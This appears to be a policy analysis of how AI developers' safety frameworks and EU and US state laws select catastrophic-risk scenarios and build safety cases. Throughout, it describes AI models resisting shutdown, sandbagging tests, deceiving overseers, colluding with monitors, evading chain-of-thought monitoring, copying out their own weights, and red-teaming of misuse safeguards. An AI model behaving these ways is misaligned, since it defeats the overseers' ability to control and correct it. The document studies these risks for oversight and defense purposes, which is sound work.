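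OpenAI lists shutdown resistance under autonomous replication and adaptation, a research category, because it considers the threat models too immature for tracking. This was reasonable in April 2025 but is harder to defend now. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A company that needs such evidence during training has good reason to include resistance to control among the dangers its safety case addresses.

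Slow erosion of institutions most clearly fails the criteria for choosing scenarios. Suppose courts, newspapers and ministries gradually hand over drafting and judgement to AI systems, until few of their staff can do the work or check it. No test of a single model could show how far this would go. Early on, institutions could reverse it by hiring and training people. Later they might not be able to, but by then no particular model release would be the cause. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and says it handles them through processes outside its framework.

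A developer can reasonably exclude this case from the thresholds that delay a release, since delaying one model would do little about a change that involves thousands of organizations and many models. But the developer can then use its policy to claim only that it found no unacceptable risk of the sudden or irreversible kinds it tested for, not that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

### The removal of persuasion

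OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among its dangers. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could produce content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on it. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published its first revision, which removed the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models.

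OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion out. The framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion did not fit the criteria. Many of the problems also needed society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where AI-generated content comes from. The company was helping to steer an industry group working on such standards, and was supporting legislation in Florida and California.

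In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse, including covert influence operations. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but its reference to severe harm suggests the third, severity. An election won through manipulation need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, although a government that came to power that way might start a war. The second criterion, that a risk be measurable, is a better reason for excluding persuasion. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk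 is hard to evaluate before release. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot changes someone's mind in a conversation, and the article mentions work at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But a developer can't infer from such a result whether the same model could change the outcome of an election, where rival campaigns and news coverage also influence voters.

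The critics objected on different grounds. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian societies. This is partly an objection to the severity floor, under which injuries count only when thousands of people are hurt. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. He also wondered whether revenue was the motive, though he offered no evidence for this in the article. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious, describing AI's persuasive power in politics as still contested.

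Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave certain risks less priority just as their systems were approaching them. Her concern applies even if persuasion never becomes catastrophic, because a threshold offers little protection if the company that set it can remove it when a model gets close. OpenAI could have addressed this concern by publishing its latest persuasion results and its assessment against each criterion when it removed the persuasion threshold, but the framework contains neither.

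The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the old Critical threshold as a reminder of how extreme the capability could be. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which called the company's argument coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

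That recommendation is sound, though a chatbot's opinion adds little support for it. In the same revision, OpenAI introduced research categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into one of these categories and could have done the same with persuasion. The framework still covers part of the danger, because its research category for long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information). Restrictions on political campaigning would not stop a model from talking an employee into switching off a monitor. Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the company's legal duties.

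### Research categories and the problem of measurement

Some risks in the five research categories need more work before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks.

| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
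| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find tests that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or plant flaws in safety code | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
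| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or speed up work on a nuclear one without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

For each category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes, but there is no deadline for moving a category onto the list of tracked risks.

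A danger can be "not yet measurable" for reasons that have little to do with how serious it is, as with nuclear weapons. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. But governments classify much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon, so the company cannot study the danger fully outside a classified setting. Designing better tests would not solve this problem, because the obstacle is access to information.

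Two other research categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, came from model autonomy, a category that OpenAI tracked in its first framework. The company split that category in 2025 and kept self-improvement on the tracked list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the revision, points out that cyber is the only Tracked Category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was good at copying itself but stayed below High in cyber would not trigger them. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers just such a model, since it excludes harm that relies on capabilities from the Tracked Categories.

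A measurability rule can therefore leave out even a serious danger because nobody has built a good test for it. The omission can also persist, because it reduces the incentive to build one. OpenAI has to test for every Tracked Category before each covered deployment, which gives it a strong reason to fund and improve those tests. Work on research categories has no such schedule, and the company has even less reason to work on a danger in neither group.

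The usual reply is that a risk nobody can measure cannot trigger a commitment. If a developer promised to pause when a model "threatened democracy", it would have to decide for itself whether that had happened, probably while a release was waiting. If critics then accused it of breaking its promise, no test could settle the dispute. Measurable thresholds make such disputes easier to resolve.

This reply is right about triggers, but the danger itself doesn't have to be measurable, because a developer can tie a safeguard to something else it can observe, such as a model's general ability or its access to tools. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It does not first have to show that the model is inclined to misbehave.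 The disadvantage is that harmless models must be monitored too, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run.

That drawback may well be acceptable for resistance to shutdown, because a developer can monitor the model's actions and restrict its access. But it is hard to think of a safeguard against slow institutional erosion that one company could apply to one model. Measurability is therefore a reasonable criterion for setting precise capability thresholds, but a poor one for deciding whether a danger deserves any safeguard.

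### What developers publish and what they withhold

Developers publish more about their models than about how they chose their scenarios. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing for major deployments, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, and its reasons for deploying. It may redact or summarize these to protect safety or intellectual property. It explains its choice of categories with five criteria, a summary of each threat model, and a few paragraphs on the categories it moved or removed.

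Much of the evidence for the scenarios is expert opinion. The Frontier Model Forum lists surveys, workshops, forecasting studies, simulated crises and comparisons with earlier technologies as ways to examine a possible danger. It acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about paths to harm and that any numbers often come from experts, whereas a nuclear engineer could use historical failure rates. Meta reports that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. OpenAI's framework does not name the experts the company consulted on its threat models or describe where they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether those experts almost all supported a scenario or were closely divided on it.

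Uplift studies provide firmer evidence, but on a narrower question. A study of novices rests on the assumption that novices are the people to worry about. Meta includes uplift studies among its evaluation methods, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask outside parties for laboratory studies when automated tests leave it unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Neither kind of study would show that the developer should have considered experts.

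Incident data could show where a list of scenarios is wrong, and Meta uses serious incidents, near misses and user feedback to look for new risks. But the criteria limit how much this data can help, because a net new harm is one that people could not cause without frontier AI, so there may be no past cases to learn from. OpenAI says that some safeguards may have to address harms that have never occurred.

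Meta also withholds the full list of steps in each scenario and the capabilities each one requires, while it works out how to balance openness with security. Withholding these details is reasonable because a detailed account of how to make and release a pathogen would help an attacker, but it makes the choice of tests hard to check. If novices usually fail at growing the pathogen and a developer mainly tests help with planning the attack, the published scores could be misleadingly reassuring or alarming, and an outside reader couldn't tell.

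## Which scenarios does the law require developers to cover?

EU and US state laws now name some of the scenarios that developers of the most advanced models must assess, whereas developers used to choose them all themselves. British regulations similarly define a "major accident" for offshore operators.

| Instrument | Legal force | Scenarios named | Severity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but a recognized way to comply with the binding AI Act | CBRN attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No figure |
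| California, SB 53 | Binding state law, enacted in September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Virtually the same as California | Virtually the same as California |
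| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Virtually the same as California | Same as California |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

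These companies can meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code.

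The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part that deals with severe risks, lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
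- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

A signatory must assess all four risks for any model the Act covers, even if its own policy omits one. For example, Anthropic's current policy has no cyberattack threshold, but the company must assess that risk because it signed the Code. Manipulation is a bigger addition for most companies, since only two of the twelve policies in METR's comparison covered large-scale manipulation.

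Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include major accidents, environmental damage, discrimination, threats to democratic processes, and concentration of power. They then identify which of the listed risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on the model.

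This test is less restrictive than OpenAI's five criteria. The case for including a risk is stronger if it develops quickly or is hard to reverse, but neither is required, so the slow erosion of institutions could qualify. A risk also doesn't have to be measurable to be included, because measurement comes later, when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

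This order is better than OpenAI's because a company cannot drop loss of control or manipulation by saying that good tests do not exist yet. But the search for other risks still depends heavily on the company's judgement. A developer could leave out the erosion of institutions, for example, by arguing that institutions already hand over work to much weaker models, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

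For every risk it identifies, a signatory must develop scenarios, model the pathways to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, and an estimate can be as brief as "moderate" or "critical". But the choice of scenarios affects the testing, because evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities and must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could get out of it. If a scenario includes an expert laboratory able to retrain the model, the company must give its evaluators comparable means.

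The Code is more precise about attackers who might steal a model's weights. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state groups. The Code defines a non-state group as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. An insider can be an AI model that tries to copy out its own weights. A signatory must cover a hostile state only if it is among the "other expected threat actors", so the signatory has to decide whether to expect one.

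A signatory must normally have given the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and the relevant test results. This is most of what a safety case needs. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, so it can examine reasoning that developers withhold from the public.

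Signatories must also review their frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage these risks, within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every 12 months after that. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for instance after a near miss involving a similar model. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. If the company changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the Commission to review the chapter itself regularly, perhaps every two years.

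### California's SB 53

California sets its list through a definition. As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

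- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so it can cover a model that gives trained virologists expert-level help with a known pathogen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds leave out this case. The cyber clause excludes attacks carried out under human oversight, so it arguably doesn't cover an attack in which criminals closely direct a model through each stage, even if the attack costs $5 billion. The EU's definition of cyber offence has no such exclusion.

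The harm must come from one incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each might not count, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. A campaign to swing an election fits none of the clauses unless the model also evades control or commits one of the listed crimes, and even then the harm would have to reach the severity floor.

The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. At least for information, this keeps standards from gradually falling as other models make more available. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Another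 amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The state defines the harms, but each company sets its own thresholds for the level of capability that would make them a serious possibility. The framework must describe how the company sets these thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

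When such a company deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal use. Assessments of internal use matter for safety cases about automated research or sabotage because a model can pose those dangers before any customer has used it.

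A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. It does not need anyone's permission, so it could raise a threshold and explain the decision a few weeks later. But breaking a framework while it is in force is unlawful. So is making a materially false statement about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes published promises more dependable, but it may also encourage companies to promise less or more vaguely.

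The state has no matching duty to review its own list of scenarios. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the act covers, but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

Penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The organization was campaigning against using the act as a national model, but its criticism is strong because California does not require an independent audit.

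### What New York and Illinois add

Illinois and New York add no scenarios to those in California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so officials may later specify some duties in more detail.

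Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. They put the Illinois penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which readers of its published summary might never learn. But a company can follow its framework fully even if the framework leaves out an important attacker. Unless auditors also examine how the company chose its scenarios, a clean audit would be evidence only that it followed its framework.

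### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI sets out its own policy in the Preparedness Framework and addresses its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it announced on 28 May 2026. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the fuller framework that the company maintains under the EU Code.

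The Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories and a minimum severity of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its minimum severity is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

| Scenario | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
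|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological agent that kills thousands | Tracked | Covered, with capability tiers |
| A chemical attack kills 200 people | Below the severity floor | Above the severity floor |
| A cyberattack causes $5 billion in property damage and no deaths | Below the severity floor | Above the severity floor |
| Terrorists build a radiological weapon | Research category | Named, but the higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats |
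| A coordinated campaign swings an election | Not tracked | Named, but with no published tiers |
| A model evades monitoring and resists shutdown | Research categories | Covered by exploratory tiers |
| AI research runs at five times its 2024 speed for months | Tracked, at Critical | Part of loss of control, with no measure of speed |

A safety case based only on the Preparedness Framework could therefore be convincing and still omit dangers that the law requires OpenAI to assess. One based only on the Frontier Governance Framework would not measure how much AI was speeding up research, and it might start too late. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model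 gets around oversight. For a model still in training, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the Preparedness Framework.

A safety case that has to satisfy both SB 53 and OpenAI's framework needs to cover every scenario in either document and use the lower severity floor, which is SB 53's. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's framework mentions only deaths where it gives the figure of 50. A gas attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would therefore exceed California's floor but not OpenAI's. The framework adopts the legal definition elsewhere, so the difference may just be imprecise drafting.

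The financial floor fell at least a hundredfold, which causes a harder problem because OpenAI hardly changed its capability thresholds. A model needs much the same abilities to reach each tier. The document's second and third tiers for biological and chemical threats repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The cyber tiers do too, except that the second adds a reference to uplift for "small organizations."

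OpenAI can defend this fairly easily for novices and biological weapons. Someone who can't make a pathogen even with the model's help can't use one to kill 60 people, let alone 6,000. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier may give material technical help to attackers who use known methods, including in campaigns against several organizations. Such a campaign might cause $1 billion in damage without any of the automation that the second tier describes. To claim that a lowest-tier model is safe by the legal standard, OpenAI would need evidence about how much damage attackers could do with such help.

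Experts present a similar difficulty. California's definition covers expert-level assistance to anyone, including an expert laboratory working with a known agent. But OpenAI's lowest CBRN tier includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", so its tiers give this scenario little weight. OpenAI also considers residual risk and safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A safety case would still have to set out that reasoning explicitly for experts.

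### Does naming a risk produce a threat model?

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Manipulation returned 13 months later in the document it wrote for regulators, so the law has at least got OpenAI to address the subject in writing again. But the document contains little of a threat model. It mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, without saying who might run them, what a model would have to do for them, or how much harm would count. It also leaves out the high-stakes decision-makers whom the EU Code names, so an attempt to manipulate a single finance minister would fit the Code's definition more clearly than OpenAI's.

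Unlike the other three areas, manipulation has no table of three tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other areas but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The Code requires both an estimate and measurable tiers for it. The published document is a summary, so leaving them out does not prove a breach. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may contain them, but nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can check.

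OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because a single request for a political post looks harmless, and only monitoring would reveal the suspicious pattern of hundreds of linked accounts requesting variations of the same post.

But monitoring works only while OpenAI can see how people use the model, so it would not detect a campaign run with stolen weights. It may also detect a campaign only after voters have seen the material. And a developer has to make its safety case before release, when there is no monitoring data on the new model. The developer could still run mock campaigns against its monitoring system and measure how many the system detects and how quickly. These tests would support a claim about the safeguard, even if OpenAI can't yet measure how persuasive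 the model is. The Code also requires model evaluations for every risk a signatory identifies, so monitoring alone would not satisfy it.

Resistance to shutdown and deception of overseers are still research categories in the Preparedness Framework, but the newer document places them under loss of control, a risk with three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it has roughly an expert's impact on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). One sign would be that it can plant subtle software flaws that survive expert review. A model reaches the third tier if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control.

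OpenAI can test for much of this, and the tiers specify the actor (the model itself) and the abilities it would need. They give less detail on how a model that had escaped monitoring would then kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI labels these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. The legal texts clearly influenced the definition, which combines the EU's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's list of crimes. It is uncertain whether those texts also led to the tiers, since OpenAI was already studying these abilities and had planned to develop its threat models further.

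All four instruments name nuclear weapons, but naming them does not give OpenAI the classified information it lacks. The Code suggests a partial remedy, "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which evaluators test a model on substitute tasks. Someone with access to the classified information would still have to confirm that the substitutes resemble the real tasks.

A threat model may therefore be thin for reasons other than reluctance to act on the risk. Google included manipulation in its policy voluntarily but labelled its threshold exploratory, which suggests that the subject is hard even for a willing developer. The law mainly makes developers repeat the work. OpenAI must reassess its governance framework at least every 12 months, and its legal department oversees the updates. Material changes go to two boards for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30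 days. Under the Code, it must also justify to the AI Office why the manipulation risk from each new covered model is acceptable. The AI Office can ask for the missing actors, pathways and tiers, but California's regulators have no similar basis because SB 53 does not name manipulation.

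## How does a scenario in a policy become claims in a safety case?

Policies and laws name dangers in broad terms, such as "cybersecurity" or "harmful manipulation", and no single test can show that a model is safe across a whole category like these. A developer has to narrow the danger step by step into a claim that a test result could support or refute. At each step, the developer replaces what it cares about with something easier to examine. The table shows these steps for one danger, a novice making a known biological agent.

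| Step | Example | What the step can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the policy | Biological weapons | Dangers the policy does not name |
| Threat model | People without expertise use a public model to start an epidemic | Other actors, such as expert laboratories or thieves who hold the weights |
| Scenario | A science graduate spends several months trying to make a known agent | Other agents and routes, and groups that pool their skills |
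| Capability | Explaining why a laboratory procedure failed | Other kinds of help, such as saving time |
| Stand-in test | Written questions about failed procedures | Hands-on skill, and whether a novice would know what to ask |
| Claim | The model does no better on the questions than a graduate with a search engine | Ability that the testers failed to bring out |

Mistakes in the lower rows can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a model might answer every written question correctly and still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Better testing doesn't correct mistakes in the top rows, which tend to make a model look safer than it is because dangers missing from the list can't count against it.

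### A cyber inability case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for cyberattack. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the developer sets out a hierarchy of claims and records "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Whenever the developer splits a claim into parts, it must add a claim that the parts cover everything relevant.

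The template's scenarios come from earlier research on the theft of model weights and from advice by the UK's AI Safety Institute, so the template needs some adjustment to fit OpenAI's High threshold. That threshold covers models that automate attacks or otherwise make large-scale attacks easier. OpenAI's Astra has shown signs of reaching even the Critical threshold, so the case below would suit a weaker model.

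The top claim would be that the model, deployed through a particular service, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. "The model is below High" is a narrower claim. To use it to support the top claim, OpenAI would also have to argue that no model below High could contribute unacceptably to an attack above its severity floor.

Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought in 2024 that nobody could reliably convert test scores into a figure for risk, and that a figure would suggest more rigour than the methods had. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify.

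The next step is to divide attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that defenders already see and understand, and novel ones, which use methods nobody yet knows. Goemans and colleagues then divide conventional attacks by actor, method and target, and rank attackers in seven tiers. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and a practitioner has three to ten. In the top tier, a well-resourced state may spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

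Combining the template with OpenAI's threshold gives sub-claims like these:

| Sub-claim | Where it comes from | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The template's main example | Scores on exercises in both skills, and the unaided scores of both groups |
| The model cannot raise an apprentice to a practitioner's level at developing malware | The template's categories | Trials in which apprentices work with and without the model |
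| The model cannot carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network by itself | OpenAI's threshold | Automated runs on simulated networks |
| The model does not let skilled attackers run far more attacks for the same money | OpenAI's threshold | Experts' time and cost per attack, with and without the model |
| Novel attacks using the model pose no unacceptable risk | The template | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and a way to take the model offline quickly |

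The third and fourth sub-claims are additions to the template, under which a model provides uplift only if it raises someone to a higher tier of attacker. Suppose a model lets an expert team attack 100 companies in the time it used to need for one. The team is still in the same tier, so the model would provide no uplift under the template, although this is the kind of scale that OpenAI's threshold describes. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for further work on larger and more frequent attacks and on AI systems that act alone. A developer that hasn't filled this gap could complete every part of the template for a model that OpenAI would rate High.

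Developers also can't test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" scenarios, those that call for the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning is reasonable for a model working alone but less convincing for one that assists people, because an expert can spot and correct mistakes that would leave a novice stuck. A model too unreliable to help a novice, such as a data analyst, might still save an expert weeks of work.

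To support the first sub-claim, the developer needs a stand-in for real attacks on power or water companies. Goemans and colleagues suggest two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In the easier discovery tasks, the model might have to locate a known flaw from a short description, and the hardest would involve complex flaws that existing tools miss. Computers can grade the exercises because the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't.

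The score needs a reference point, so the developer should measure how non-experts and apprentices perform on the same exercises using only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10 percent, apprentices solve 40 percent, and non-experts with the model solve 30 percent. The sub-claim still holds, because the model has not brought non-experts up to an apprentice's level. But it has tripled their success rate, and a reader who saw only the sub-claim would not know that.

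These baselines are hard to get right because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals. The template also lists a conflict of interest as a defeater, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to choose exercises the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to validate the choice of exercises.

The developer must then decide whether to run the exercises with the model working alone, with a person guiding it, or with volunteers using it as a chatbot. The results may differ, because an attacker with some technical skill could achieve more by building an automated agent around the model than by chatting with it. Evaluators also have to bring out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could. For a sophisticated attacker, that means giving the model tools, further training it on relevant examples, and continuing until more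 effort yields little improvement. Even then, a state might have private data on software flaws that would improve the model further.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also explain a low score. Goemans and colleagues considered 2024 models very unlikely to be capable of this. A developer should not simply repeat that judgement now, because OpenAI has made sandbagging a research category.

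For novel attacks, the template has the developer promise to watch for new attacks and respond, instead of making an inability argument, because nobody can test a model on methods that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm might come faster than the response, and that a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has publicly released a model's weights can't withdraw them.

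The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities to the claims, which would show how doubt accumulates. A developer who is 90 percent sure of each of five independent steps should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold. If one step failed, the conclusion might still be true, but the developer would no longer have shown it.

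### When safety depends on safeguards

Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer's safety case must rest on mitigations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a "control safety case".

Anthropic had to make this change in May 2025, when it activated protections for its latest model at ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels. Its October 2024 plans for these protections, which Anthropic (2026) still lists, describe four layers of defense against misuse. Access controls vary the safeguards by user. Classifiers, smaller models that detect dangerous content, screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards, and a rapid-response process finds and fixes jailbreaks.

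ASL-3 also includes a standard for protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic narrowed this standard in the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections. Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An argument that Anthropic met the standard would therefore not cover a skilled employee who decided to steal the model.

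Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that a developer at this capability level should make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. To make the argument, a developer has to show how much its protections reduce the danger, not just list them.

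Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer might do this for misuse through its products. The developer begins by converting its policy's verbal risk level into a number, such as a maximum for expected deaths per year. It then measures how much effort the safeguards cost an attacker:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests and keep it from the staff who build the safeguards.
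2. A red team, whose members earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures. It then combines the results into a curve showing how long it takes to get a given number of requests answered.

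The developer enters this curve into an "uplift model" of novices who try to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

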